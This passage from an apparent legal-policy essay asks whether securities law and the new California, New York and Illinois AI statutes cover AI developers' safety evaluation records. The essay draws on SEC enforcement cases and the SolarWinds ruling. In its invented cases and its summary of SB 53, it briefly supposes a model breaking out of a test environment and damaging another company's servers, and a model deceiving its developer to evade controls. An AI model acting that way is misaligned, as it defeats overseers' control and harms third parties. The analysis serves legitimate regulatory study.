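Enron, an energy trader, went bankrupt in December 2001, nearly 24 years after the 1977 accounting provisions became law. It had used partnerships to keep debts off its balance sheet. The next summer WorldCom, a telephone company, admitted that it had inflated its profits by recording billions of dollars of ordinary running costs as investments. Both companies were issuers, so the accounting provisions already applied to them. In July 2002 Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which kept those provisions and required named people to take public responsibility for compliance.

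Section 302 of the new Act requires the chief executive and the chief financial officer to sign a certification in every annual and quarterly report. They state that they have reviewed the report, that as far as they know it contains no materially false or misleading statement, and that the accounts fairly present the company's finances. They also accept responsibility for the controls and give their conclusions about how well the controls work. They must have told the auditors and the board's audit committee about any significant deficiency, and about any fraud, however small, by people with an important role in the controls.

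Section 906 adds a second certification, under criminal law. An officer who signs it knowing that the report does not comply faces up to 10 years in prison and a $1 million fine, or up to 20 years and $5 million for doing so willfully. If these sections had been in force in April 2001, filing Akorn's annual report would have required its chief financial officer to vouch publicly for controls that Deloitte had criticized in writing.

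Section 404(a) also requires management to assess the company's financial controls once a year and publish the result. The Government Accountability Office's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025) explains that managers cannot call the controls effective if they have found even one material weakness, which is a flaw serious enough to leave a reasonable possibility that a significant error in the accounts will not be caught in time. Miscounting one shelf of drills would be an error by the tool wholesaler's staff, but the wholesaler probably has a material weakness if nobody at any of its warehouses ever compares the stock with the books, even if no drills are missing.

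What the public learns about controls therefore depends on materiality, a threshold the SEC had refused to read into the 1977 duties. A large company could break the FCPA by recording a $500 bribe as a taxi fare and still truthfully report that its controls were effective. The assessment also covers controls only as they stood on the last day of the financial year, so a company that finds a weakness in March and fixes it by autumn can report that its controls were effective in December. That may be good enough for annual accounts, but an AI developer can release several models between assessments.

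Section 404(b) requires the outside auditors of larger companies to attest to management's assessment. The auditor must therefore test controls that an audit of the accounts alone would normally leave untested. At the wholesaler, the auditor might pick forty large payments and look for the second signature on each.

Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved its accounts, and Congress decided that auditors needed supervision too. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a private nonprofit under the SEC's control, registers the firms that audit listed companies, inspects their work, sets their standards and disciplines them. Auditors must also have controls of their own. *SEC Approval of QC 1000 Amendments a 'Significant Milestone for the PCAOB'* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the SEC gave final approval to a PCAOB standard on how firms manage audit quality,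 due to take effect on December 15.

### Information that never reaches the ledger

An officer who certifies a report only to the best of his knowledge could protect himself by knowing very little. SEC Rule 13a-15 makes this harder by requiring disclosure controls, which are procedures to ensure that the company records any information it may have to disclose and gets it to the managers who decide on disclosure in time for them to act on it.

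Suppose a batch of the wholesaler's drills starts catching fire. The stock counts are right and every sale is in the books, so the financial controls have worked. But if the complaints stay in the customer service department, the executives may sign a quarterly report that does not mention a likely recall. Good disclosure controls would have brought the complaints to the executives. The two kinds of control overlap, because once a recall becomes probable, the accounts may have to include its cost.

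Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026) describes a dispute over information of this kind. A shareholder group complained to the SEC about SpaceX's filing to go public, which did not mention that many of xAI's co-founders had left after SpaceX bought it. A stock count or bank reconciliation would not reveal this omission, because a resignation is not a transaction. A dangerous test result is not a transaction either, but a listed AI developer may have to disclose it. Disclosure controls are therefore closer than the accounting controls of 1977 to what a safety duty would need. But disclosure controls get less outside scrutiny, because auditors attest only to financial controls.

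### Companies that do without the auditor's opinion

Many listed companies do not need an attestation. In 2010 Congress permanently exempted those with a public float (the value of the shares in public hands) of less than $75 million. Two years later it exempted "emerging growth companies" for up to five years; these must now have annual revenue below $1.235 billion. In 2020 the SEC also exempted companies with a float below $700 million and revenue below $100 million, a change aimed mainly at biotechnology firms. Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Nvidia are far too large to qualify for any of these exemptions.

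Newly listed companies of any size also get some time before they need an auditor's attestation. Gibson Dunn's *SEC Proposes Amendments to Streamline and Recalibrate Filer Status Determinations* explains that a company now becomes a "large accelerated filer", the category with the strictest duties, only after it has been reporting for 12 months and has filed one annual report. SpaceX and Anthropic both listed in 2026. If they keep their accounts by calendar year, neither needs an attestation until its report for 2027.

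They may get much longer. In May 2026 the SEC proposed to require attestation only from companies that have been reporting for at least 60 months and have had a float of $2 billion or more for two years in a row. The SEC's *Enhancing the Public Company Reporting Framework* (2026) says the aim is to encourage more companies to go public and stay public. About 19% of listed companies would need an attestation, though they account for 93.5% of the total public float. SpaceX and Anthropic would not need one until their reports for 2031, a longer wait than ChatGPT had existed when they listed.

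Under the SEC's proposal, management would still have to assess its company's controls every year (Cooley, *SEC Proposes Simplified Filer Status Rules and Expanded Disclosure Accommodations*, 2026). But Georgiev (2026), a law professor who wrote to the SEC about the proposal, calculates that the number of companies that need an auditor's opinion on their controls would fall by about 1,600, or 58%. One of the newly exempt companies would be GE Vernova, a maker of power equipment with a public float of $144 billion. It already obtains an auditor's opinion, and would be exempt only because it separated from General Electric less than five years ago. Georgiev favors simpler categories but thinks the SEC has lost sight of the reason for exempting small and new companies.

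The New York Stock Exchange has a similar plan for internal audit, which grew quickly after 1977. *IIA urges SEC to reject NYSE audit proposal* (Cohn, 2026) reports that the exchange wants to give newly listed companies up to five years to set up an internal audit function, and that the internal auditors' professional body has asked the SEC to reject the plan. If regulators attached AI safety duties to these categories, the newest listed developers would have the lightest duties.

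### What certification costs

Nobody knows exactly what Section 404 costs, because companies use the same staff and software for other work and auditors seldom bill separately for the attestation. GAO's 2025 report instead looked at audit fees for 98 companies that lost their exemption between 2019 and 2023. The median increase was $219,000, or 13%, in the year of the change. Fees had also risen by a median of $80,000 the year before, perhaps because some companies paid to have their controls checked early. The median increase the year after was only $47,000.

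Companies usually lose the exemption by growing, and growing companies pay more for audits anyway. GAO therefore controlled for revenue in a second analysis and still found costs 19% higher at companies that needed the attestation. GAO does not claim that this figure holds for American companies in general.

Companies also pay to test their own controls. In a 2023 survey by the consulting firm Protiviti, those with more than $10 billion in revenue spent about $1.8 million on average, less than 0.02% of revenue. For audits, Fox News' *Sarbanes-Oxley Takes Toll on Smaller Firms* cites an earlier GAO finding that companies worth $75 million or less paid a median of $1.14 in fees for every $100 of revenue, compared with 13 cents at companies worth over $1 billion. The SEC had postponed Section 404 for companies that small, though, so much of the gap probably reflects the fixed cost of having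 any audit.

Costs can also grow without any change in the rules. One audit committee member told GAO that auditors' hours testing controls at one company had risen from 3,000 in 2012 to 8,000 in 2024, and the fees from about $900,000 to $3 million. The member blamed the PCAOB's demands. PCAOB officials replied that their standard had not changed since 2007 and that they applied it as they always had. Other people in the industry told GAO that PCAOB inspectors now raised more minor issues and wanted more documentation. A safety duty written in general terms could become more expensive in the same way, with its cost depending heavily on what inspectors asked for.

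The $75 million line let researchers estimate the effects of Section 404 as a whole, because companies below it could delay compliance while slightly larger ones could not. Iliev (2010), in *The Effect of SOX Section 404*, compared the two groups and found that compliance made reported earnings more conservative, meaning companies were slower to count uncertain gains. Compliance also imposed real costs and, on balance, reduced the market value of small firms. Companies close to the line should be alike in most other ways, so this is better evidence of cause and effect than a survey. But some may have kept their float down to stay exempt, making the two groups less alike. The result also applies only to companies near the line, since a cost that hurts a $75 million company might be too small to matter to one the size of Microsoft.

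Allen and Lewis-Western (2025) told a House subcommittee that financial regulation has important indirect costs that can arise at companies of any size. *Has Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act Discouraged Corporate Investment?* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2018) describes earlier researchers' argument that Sarbanes-Oxley made companies invest less and take fewer risks. *SOX after Ten Years*, a review of research on the Act, found the evidence on risk-taking inconclusive. Reduced risk-taking is a cost to shareholders, but it would be part of the purpose of a duty concerning dangerous AI models.

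### Corrected accounts as evidence

One possible benefit of this spending is more accurate accounts, which researchers usually measure by counting restatements, in which a company admits that figures it has already published were wrong. GAO examined 100 restatements from 2022 and 2023, and in 93 of them management said that its financial controls had been ineffective. This is weak evidence that good controls prevent errors, because a company that has just admitted a serious error can hardly say that its controls worked. GAO also looked only at companies that had restated, so its sample can't be used to estimate how many others had weak controls and accurate books.

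Comparing exempt companies with the rest is more informative, and the results are mixed. SEC figures for 2014 to 2016, which GAO reproduces, give the share of companies that made a material restatement in an average year:

| Type of company | Auditor's attestation | Restated per year |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest companies | Exempt | 2.5% |
| Mid-sized companies | Required | 2.7% |
| Largest companies | Required | 1.5% |
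| Emerging growth companies | Exempt | 4.0% |

The smallest companies did no worse than the mid-sized ones, which suggests that the auditor's opinion did not make a large difference. The emerging growth companies did do worse, but they were also younger, and young companies may make more mistakes regardless of who checks their controls.

A rise in restatements can be a good sign if closer testing is uncovering old errors. This may explain why restatements, by another count in the GAO report, peaked in 2006, two years after larger companies first had to obtain attestations. *SOX after Ten Years* concluded that the quality of financial reporting seemed to have improved after the Act, but that research had not firmly established the Act as the cause. Researchers could make even these rough comparisons for AI safety records only if developers had to publish a correction whenever a reported test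 result turned out to be wrong.

### Warnings before the error came out

Even if reports on controls prevented no errors, investors could use them to judge which accounts to distrust. GAO describes a 2023 study of companies that later restated their accounts. In 34% of cases, the auditor had declared the controls ineffective while the accounts were wrong or in the year before. In the other 66%, the auditor had given a favorable opinion and revised it after the problem became public. If an outside check on AI safety controls performed equally well, there would be no advance warning for about two-thirds of faulty reports.

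We cannot tell from the study why the auditors missed so much. Some weaknesses are hard to find by testing a sample of payments, and managers who misstate their accounts have good reason to hide the weaknesses that let them do it. Auditors may also be reluctant to call a client's controls ineffective until an error forces them to.

Warnings can also be unreliable because a company that reports ineffective controls may never restate its accounts. A 2024 report by the Center for Audit Quality, an accounting industry group, found that companies with material restatements were more likely to have ineffective controls, but that reports of ineffective controls did not predict restatements. Both findings can be true. Suppose 100 of 1,000 companies report ineffective controls, and 30 of the 1,000 later restate, including ten that gave the warning. A company that gave the warning is then over four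 times as likely to restate as one that did not, but 90 of the 100 warnings are not followed by a restatement, and 20 of the 30 restatements happen without a warning.

### Controls and fraud

Most restatements correct honest mistakes. One study that GAO cites linked only 312 of 18,797 restatements to fraud, less than 2%. A law could therefore make accounts much more accurate without reducing dishonesty, which was what worried Congress in 1977.

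Weak controls and fraud tend to occur together. In a 2017 study of 127 frauds, auditors had reported a material weakness beforehand in 36 cases (28%), and such reports helped predict which companies would turn out to have a fraud within three years. In 2024 an association of fraud examiners found that a lack of controls was the most common contributor to fraud, at 32% of cases, and that someone had overridden existing controls in another 19%. Joseph Hale's false board minutes were this kind of override. Stricter controls help less against a chief executive who can order people to ignore them, but the certifications at least make him sign a statement that prosecutors could later use against him.

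GAO also reviewed 55 SEC enforcement cases from 2022 and 2023 over accounting violations and found that 47 involved weak controls or materially misleading statements. This count is poor evidence that weak controls cause fraud, because it combines the two problems. The SEC also chooses what to allege, and Deming observes that the agency can point to some breakdown in a company's controls after almost any financial irregularity.

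These figures don't measure how many frauds the certifications prevented. Researchers can count only discovered frauds, and better controls could deter some frauds while exposing others. Known cases might then rise even as total fraud fell.

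## Whether securities law already reaches safety records

Congress wrote the accounting provisions for money and property, but it used general words. The provisions refer to "records", "assets" and "management's general or specific authorization", and a listed AI developer has all of these. A lawyer could therefore argue that the provisions already cover safety records.

### The argument for coverage

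The argument starts with a model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produces and that determine how the model behaves. Anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model. The weights are expensive to produce and the company earns money from them, so they are assets. An issuer must have controls that give reasonable assurance that people get access to assets only with management's authorization. Releasing a model lets outsiders use the weights, so a release also needs authorization. The company's safety framework sets the conditions for that authorization, and the evaluation logs show whether a model has met them. The logs are "records" in the broad sense that Judge Vining adopted in the World-Wide Coin case, so they have to be accurate.

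If all this is right, the employee who marked twenty dangerous answers as server crashes has falsified the company's books, and a manager who knowingly releases a model without the required approval has circumvented its accounting controls. The SEC could sue the company in either case without showing that any investor was misled.

Each step depends on reading a word more broadly than an accountant would. The SEC made similar arguments several times in the years before 2024, usually in settlements, where the company agreed to pay and no court ruled on the theory.

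### Buybacks and a cyberattack

In February and March 2018, the oil refiner Andeavor bought back 2.6 million of its own shares at an average price of $97. About a month later, it announced that Marathon Petroleum would acquire it for over $150 a share (BCLP's *SEC Charges Andeavor LLC with Stock Buyback Controls Violations* gives the figures). The shareholders who sold missed out on at least $53 a share, or nearly $140 million in total.

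This would have been insider trading if Andeavor had meant to profit from secret news of the merger. But its legal department had concluded, one day before the two chief executives were due to meet to resume their talks, that the company had no such information. The SEC did not allege fraud, which would have required proof of scienter. It found that the lawyers' "abbreviated and informal process" was a failure of internal accounting controls, and Andeavor paid a $20 million penalty.

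SEC commissioners Peirce and Roisman voted against the settlement with Andeavor. In *Statement of Commissioners Peirce and Roisman on Andeavor LLC* (2020), they saw no evidence that the company had accounted for the buyback wrongly. Its board had authorized $2 billion of purchases, and its chief executive had ordered $250 million of them.

Their main argument came from the auditing standards that supplied the law's four objectives. Those standards separated accounting controls from "administrative controls", which include the procedures that lead management to authorize a transaction. Checking an invoice against a purchase order is an accounting control, while deciding whether the company needs the goods is an administrative matter that auditors did not have to evaluate. The standards also rejected reading "safeguarding" assets as "protection against something undesirable", because that meaning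 might cover any procedure that affects management's decisions.

The SEC continued to use the provision this way. In November 2023 the cable company Charter Communications agreed to pay $25 million over its own buybacks. Its board had authorized purchases under trading plans that met SEC Rule 10b5-1, which protects a company from insider trading claims if it fixes its purchases in advance and gives up the power to change them. Charter's plans had "accordion" provisions that left it some discretion over later purchases. The SEC faulted Charter for having no reasonable way to check whether that discretion was consistent with the board's authorization.

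Davis Polk's *Is everything an accounting control violation now?* points out that Charter had controls for obtaining the board's approval, staying within its financial limits and recording the buybacks accurately. The law firm warned that the SEC's theory could extend to any use of a company's assets that departs from an internal authorization. That would include releasing a model without the approval the company's policy requires.

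The SEC's case against R.R. Donnelley, a printing and marketing company, had even less to do with accounting. In late 2021 hackers broke into its network and took 70 gigabytes of data, including data from 29 of its 22,000 clients. The company's detection system had been issuing alerts since November 29. An outside security contractor passed on three but held back at least 20 others, and Donnelley did not respond properly until December 23, after another company warned it. Donnelley found no evidence that the hackers had reached its financial systems. The SEC concluded in June 2024 that the company's computer systems were "assets" and that its poor handling of the alerts was a failure to control access to those assets. Donnelley paid about $2.1 million.

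Commissioner Hester Peirce dissented again, this time with Mark Uyeda. They had called the controls provision a "Swiss Army Statute" in the Charter case, and the title of their new statement refers to a tool on such a knife. In *Hey, look, there's a hoof cleaner!*, Peirce and Uyeda (2024) argued that the law protects only assets that companies exchange in transactions. They contrasted the case with frauds the SEC described in 2018, in which criminals posed as executives or suppliers by email and persuaded staff to wire them money. Those were failures of accounting controls because outsiders took the companies' cash. In their view, Donnelley's computers might process transactions but were not what the company was buying or selling.

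### SolarWinds and the meaning of "accounting"

One month after the Donnelley settlement, a court finally ruled on the theory. SolarWinds sells software for managing computer networks. Hackers whom the US government linked to Russian intelligence had hidden malicious code in updates to its Orion product, and thousands of customers, including federal agencies, installed the updates. The company disclosed the attack in December 2020. In October 2023 the SEC sued SolarWinds and Timothy Brown, its chief information security officer. Morrison Foerster's *The SEC Backs Down in Landmark Cybersecurity Enforcement Case Against SolarWinds* calls it the SEC's first lawsuit against an individual over a cybersecurity incident. Unlike Andeavor, Charter and Donnelley, SolarWinds asked a judge to dismiss the case.

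The SEC argued that SolarWinds' network, source code and products were assets, and that the company had failed to maintain adequate internal accounting controls because weak passwords and careless access rights had let people reach those assets without management's authorization. The SEC could make almost the same argument about model weights, which, like source code, are valuable files that a thief can copy.

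Judge Paul Engelmayer of the Southern District of New York dismissed this claim on July 18, 2024. His ruling depended on the word "accounting", not on whether source code is valuable. Congress had required a system of internal accounting controls, which he took to mean controls over a company's financial accounting. Restricting access to assets is one of that system's four objectives, and he read it in light of the other three. A password policy is not meant to catch errors in the accounts, even if it is very important to a software company.

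Engelmayer also considered what else the SEC could regulate if its reading of the law were correct. JD Supra's *New York Federal Court Refuses to Extend Accounting Controls Requirements* quotes his examples, which include padlocks on storage sheds and "safety measures at water parks". A park that injures its visitors loses their goodwill, and goodwill is an asset, so the SEC could treat the number of lifeguards as an accounting matter. The same reasoning would apply to an AI developer whose model hurts people, and it is hard to see how a court could accept it for safety records but not for lifeguards.

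The padlocks are a less convincing example, because everyone agrees that the 1977 law covers a wholesaler's locked storeroom. Peirce and Uyeda's distinction handles this case better, because the wholesaler sells the goods in the storeroom, whereas Donnelley did not sell its computers.

Earlier rulings gave the SEC little support. The decisions on World-Wide Coin and on Akorn's finance chief, Rita McConville, were about missing records and unreconciled accounts. In *SEC v. Cavco Industries*, a federal judge in Arizona allowed a controls claim against a maker of manufactured homes to go ahead in 2022. The SEC alleged that Cavco's chief executive had used company money to buy shares in other companies without following Cavco's investment policy. The case shows that the provision can apply to a breach of company policy even if the books record every purchase correctly. But buying shares is a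 financial transaction, so the case is compatible with Engelmayer's reading and does not support applying the provision to passwords or model weights.

### Weights, releases and logs

Model weights are assets in the everyday sense, but they fit less well into a system of accounting controls. Under US accounting rules, companies generally treat research and development costs as expenses when they incur them, so weights that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to produce may appear on the balance sheet at a small fraction of that sum, or not at all. The company may then have no recorded asset to compare with the real one. Even a perfect count of assets would not reveal that someone had copied the weights, because copying leaves the original in place.

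Under Peirce and Uyeda's test, the result would depend on the developer's business. A developer that sells licensed copies of its weights is exchanging them in a transaction. One that keeps the weights on its own servers and sells only the model's answers is using them more as a factory uses a machine. It would be strange for the law to protect weights from theft only at companies that sell copies of them, which suggests that Congress was not regulating this kind of theft.

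A release is closer to the subject of the law, because it usually leads to sales. The company needs controls to ensure that someone with authority has approved the prices and contracts. The safety review comes earlier, as part of deciding whether to sell at all, and the 1970s auditing standards would have classed it as an administrative control. A board could partly change this by resolving that nobody may sell a model until the safety committee has approved it. Any sale before then would be a transaction without management's authorization, which the statute's words describe. Peirce and Roisman admitted that those words, read in isolation, might support such a broad reading, but thought it would leave the word "accounting" with no meaning. A release only to the company's own staff would be harder still to bring within the law, because it need not involve a sale.

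The argument is weakest for the evaluation logs. A log is a record in form, but it describes how software behaved, not a transaction or a disposition of assets. The SEC did not accuse SolarWinds of keeping false books, so Engelmayer had no reason to interpret the record-keeping clause, but his reasoning makes a broad reading of it less likely. If "access to assets" does not cover a break-in to a company's source code, a clause about disposing of assets is unlikely to cover test scores.

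The duty applies to what a test costs. A developer that spends $2 million on computing and staff for an evaluation must record that spending accurately. But it could keep invented test results in its files without violating the clause.

### Incidents that investors may need to know about

Disclosure controls, unlike accounting controls, also cover nonfinancial information. The SEC showed how far they can extend in February 2023, when the video game company Activision Blizzard agreed to pay $35 million to settle charges that it had inadequate disclosure controls and had violated a rule protecting whistleblowers. Activision had told investors that its business depended on attracting and keeping skilled employees. But it had no adequate system for collecting complaints of workplace misconduct from its units, so the people responsible for its disclosures could not judge whether the complaints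 mattered to investors.

The SEC alleged that Activision's management lacked the information to know whether the company's disclosures were adequate. It did not allege that Activision had published anything misleading. Akin Gump's *The SEC Reminds Companies Not to Forget the S in ESG* (2023) advised that the settlement widened the range of nonfinancial information that companies may need to track. Safety incidents seem to belong in that range more clearly than workplace complaints do, at least for a company whose main product is an AI model. If such a company warns investors that a dangerous failure could damage its business, its executives need some way to learn of such failures.

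Activision settled, so again no court reviewed the theory. SolarWinds, however, won a court ruling on its disclosure controls. The company had a written plan for rating security incidents and sending the serious ones to executives. In 2020 two customers reported suspicious activity involving Orion, and staff rated both incidents too low, so the reports never reached executives. Engelmayer held that mistakes like these do not prove that the system was defective. The SEC had not shown that the plan was badly designed or that it often produced such errors.

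Both outcomes can be right, because Activision allegedly had no adequate system and SolarWinds had one that failed twice. A reasonable procedure for reporting incidents therefore gives an AI developer considerable protection, even if staff misjudge an important incident. That is consistent with the "reasonable assurance" standard for accounting controls, but it also means the rule does little to make any particular record accurate.

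The SEC also sued over the internal statements that Brown signed for the executives who certified the company's filings. Morrison Foerster's *The SEC’s Risk Disclosure and Controls Claims Against SolarWinds* reports that Engelmayer dismissed those claims as "logically unsustainable". The ruling would give some comfort to a head of safety who signs similar statements for a chief executive, but it would not protect someone who knowingly helped deceive investors.

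### False statements about safety

Engelmayer allowed one important claim against SolarWinds to proceed, a fraud claim over the "Security Statement" the company had published on its website since 2017. The statement said that SolarWinds used strong passwords and gave employees only the access they needed. The SEC alleged that internal documents showed this was untrue for years and that Brown knew it. SolarWinds had written the statement for customers, but Engelmayer reasoned that investors could read it too and that a software company's security would matter to them. He dismissed claims over blog posts, podcasts and press releases in which the company praised its security in vaguer terms.

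AI developers publish many statements of both kinds. "We take safety seriously" is too general for an investor to rely on, so it is unlikely to support a fraud case. A system card that reports 400 questions about nerve agents and a refusal rate of 99% makes a factual claim that the evaluation log can prove or disprove. Under Engelmayer's ruling, it would not matter that the developer wrote the system card mainly for researchers and customers.

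Promises about the future are more complicated. A safety framework may say that the company will not release a model above a certain level of risk. If executives were already ignoring that policy when they published it, the statement was false. If they meant it and later changed their minds, it was not fraudulent, though failing to update it could create legal problems.

Fraud law therefore applies to safety records indirectly, through what a company tells the public about them, so a developer that publishes no test results can't misstate them. Even when a developer does publish results, fraud cases are hard to win because they require proof of materiality and scienter. A wrong score on a test that doesn't affect sales or the release date may not be material to investors, even if it matters a great deal to other people. Scienter will be hard to prove if the executives who approved the system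 card believed a log that a subordinate had falsified.

At that stage of the case, Engelmayer had to assume that the SEC's allegations were true. He ruled that the Security Statement could be fraudulent, but no court ever decided whether it was.

### How the case ended

On July 2, 2025, before Engelmayer had ruled on whether the remaining claims should go to trial, the SEC and the defendants told him that they had agreed on a settlement in principle. McGuireWoods' *SEC Voluntarily Dismisses Landmark Enforcement Action Against SolarWinds and Its CISO* (2025) notes that they asked for time to finish the paperwork and let the commissioners vote on the settlement. No settlement followed, and on November 20 the SEC dropped the whole case "with prejudice", meaning it cannot sue SolarWinds or Brown again over the same conduct. Under the SEC's *Joint Stipulation to Dismiss, and Releases* (2025),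 neither defendant paid anything, and both gave up any claims against the SEC arising from the lawsuit.

Lawyers had expected the SEC to appeal the 2024 ruling, but it dropped the case instead. No appeals court has endorsed Engelmayer's reading of "accounting" or Vining's broad 1983 definition of "records", and a trial judge's decision does not bind other judges, even in the same district. A court considering an AI developer's logs could therefore follow either judge or neither. Engelmayer's opinion is likely to be more persuasive on whether the law extends beyond accounting, because he had to decide that question and Vining did not.

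The SEC has not said whether it now accepts his reading. The SEC's *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025) announced the dismissal but cautioned that it "does not necessarily reflect the Commission's position on any other case". The agency did not withdraw its orders against Andeavor, Charter and Donnelley. But Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *SolarWinds Dismissed* (2025) treats the dismissal as a sign of a narrower approach to enforcement. The commission's membership supports this interpretation, since Peirce and Uyeda, who had dissented from the theory, were both still commissioners when the SEC dropped the case.

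An AI developer therefore has little reason at present to fear an accounting case over its safety tests, though a future commission with different members might bring one. The SEC generally has five years to seek a civil penalty, so it could still sue in 2031 over a log falsified today.

### Five invented cases

Suppose a listed developer pays an outside testing firm $300,000 to leave an alarming result out of its report, and records the payment as "data labeling". This almost certainly violates the books-and-records duty, because the entry misdescribes the payment, as the manufacturer's $50,000 "consulting fee" did. But if the company recorded the same payment as "fee to testing firm for omitting results", its books would be accurate, and the SEC would need a different law to object to the report.

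At another developer, an engineer who wants to meet a launch date changes a model's danger score in the evaluation log from 31% to 12%, and nobody is paid. The accounting provisions probably do not apply, because the score does not record a transaction. They might apply if a customer had agreed to pay an extra $5 million for a model that scored below 20%, because the log would then be the evidence for that revenue, and the company could hardly deny that it was part of the books. Without a contract of that kind, the SEC's best chance is a fraud case over the system card, if the company published the 12% figure. Success would be possible but far from certain, because the SEC would have to show that the difference mattered to investors and that whoever was responsible for the publication knew about the change or was reckless.

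A product manager might put a model on sale before the safety committee has signed the form that company policy requires. The SEC could cite Charter to argue that the release lacked management's authorization. SolarWinds and the commissioners' dissents support the opposite view, and a court would probably agree with them because the missing signature doesn't affect the accounts. The SEC would have a better argument if the board itself had made the signature a condition of signing any customer contract, but it would still be relying on a theory it has tested only in settlements. If the company told the public that every release gets a safety review while managers routinely skipped it, fraud would be the more promising charge.

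An employee copying the weights to a personal drive and taking them home comes closest to the statute's wording, because the company has failed to prevent unauthorized access to an asset. In June 2024, after the Donnelley settlement, a cautious lawyer would have told the company that it might be liable. After the SolarWinds decision, it probably isn't, though an appeals court could still disagree. If the employee had instead delivered the copy to a paying customer and kept the sale off the books, the company would have an unrecorded transaction, which the accounting provisions plainly cover. The theft might also matter enough to investors that the company has to disclose it, and its disclosure controls should then bring it to the right executives' attention.

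In the last case, a model breaks out of its restricted environment during a test and damages another company's servers. The safety team files an accurate account, but nobody tells the people drafting the annual report. Rule 13a-15 clearly applies to procedures for passing on this kind of information. Whether the company has violated it depends on why the drafters were not told. If the safety team had no instructions to report incidents outside its own department, the company is in a position like Activision's and the SEC has a good case. If there was a sensible procedure and someone misjudged how serious the incident was, the company can rely on SolarWinds. If the team's account had been false, good disclosure controls would only have passed the false account to the executives.

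## What other laws and promises already require of AI safety records

Since 2025, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws written for AI developers, the European Union's rules for large models have come into force, and six companies have signed an agreement with the White House. Falsifying an evaluation log might violate one of these laws or the agreement even if it doesn't violate the securities laws.

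### A safety policy the state can enforce

California acted first, with *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53. It covers "frontier developers", which have trained or begun to train a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of its duties apply to large frontier developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year, counting affiliates. The law applies to both listed and unlisted companies, so OpenAI can't avoid it by staying private.

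A large developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must cover ten subjects, including the thresholds at which a model's abilities become dangerous and how test results affect release decisions. The developer chooses what to say about each. The legislature found that the major developers had already adopted such frameworks voluntarily, but that some reported too little.

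The duty to comply fills one of the gaps in securities law. If a framework requires the safety committee's signature before a release, a developer that sells a model without it has violated SB 53, and California can prove the violation without a theory about accounting controls. But the developer can rewrite its framework, and it has 30 days to publish a material change and its reasons. It could apparently loosen a rule, release a model and explain the change afterward.

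When a large developer releases a model, it must also publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, which can be part of a system card. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do over $1 billion of damage, because a model helped to make a weapon, did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it, or escaped its developer's control. The developer must also regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models its own staff use. The accounting provisions hardly apply to this internal use.

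SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, whether or not an investor relied on them. It exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. In the case of the engineer who changed a danger score from 31% to 12%, executives who honestly believed the lower figure when they published it would probably be protected. California could argue that the company never published the required summary of its results, because 12% was not the result, and that the good-faith exception does not apply to that duty. Even then, the violation would lie in what the company published, because SB 53 does not make changing the log itself an offense.

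The law does not require the company to keep the log either. Its only retention rule covers redactions. A developer that blacks out part of a published document, for instance to protect trade secrets, must keep the redacted information for five years. So a developer that publishes a short summary without redactions could delete the transcripts the next day.

SB 53 also requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. The definition is narrow. An employee's theft of model weights is reportable only if it leads to death or injury. A model's escape during a test may not be reportable either, even if it damages another company's servers. If nobody is hurt and the damage is not catastrophic, the developer must report the escape only if the model deceived the developer to get around its controls, the deception showed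 a materially higher catastrophic risk, and the test was not designed to provoke that behavior.

The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. By comparison, Anthropic raised more than $100 billion when it went public. The law also bars smaller frontier developers from making false statements about catastrophic risk, but only large frontier developers face the civil penalty.

### The test records New York decided not to require

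New York came close to imposing a books-and-records duty for evaluation logs. According to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, the version of the RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have required developers to record the tests and results behind any assessment of a model in enough detail for third parties to replicate the testing. Developers would have had to keep these records for as long as the model was in use, plus five years. The original text from the New York State Senate set the same period for a developer's safety protocol, including the dates of every revision. An investigator could then have seen whether a developer had loosened a rule just before a release.

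Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025, after legislators agreed to bring it closer to California's SB 53. She signed the amended version on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) replaced the original article with one that follows SB 53 closely, often word for word. The amendment dropped the duty to keep test records and adopted California's five-year rule for redacted material. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the final Act also lacks the third-party audit in earlier drafts. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) attributes its removal to negotiations with "heavy industry influence".

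The abandoned rule had a practical advantage over one that only required accuracy, because an outsider who doubted a recorded score could have followed the description, rerun the test and compared the results.

The amended RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It is stricter than SB 53 in a few respects, with a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will administer it and may consider additional reporting or publication requirements. That power might let the office demand fuller test results, but it would be a weaker basis for regulating records that a company keeps but never publishes or reports.

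### Compulsory audits in Illinois, optional ones in California

On July 6, 2026, Illinois became the third state with a law of this kind and the first to require an outside audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The three state laws are fairly uniform because the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* also takes most of its definitions and duties from SB 53. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues nevertheless describe the state laws as an emerging patchwork.

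From January 1, 2028, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it complies with the law's rules on frameworks and published reports. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor must assess the developer's internal controls in detail, and the lead auditor must sign the report. The developer then has 30 days to publish a redacted copy.

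The Illinois audit requirement resembles the auditor's attestation under Section 404(b) of Sarbanes-Oxley, but it has no exemption for newly listed companies. If the SEC adopts its proposal to delay attestation, Anthropic will need an outside audit of its safety controls years before it needs one of its financial controls. Sarbanes-Oxley also requires managers to assess the controls and sign their names, whereas Illinois requires only the auditor to sign, so a chief executive doesn't have to vouch personally for the safety controls.

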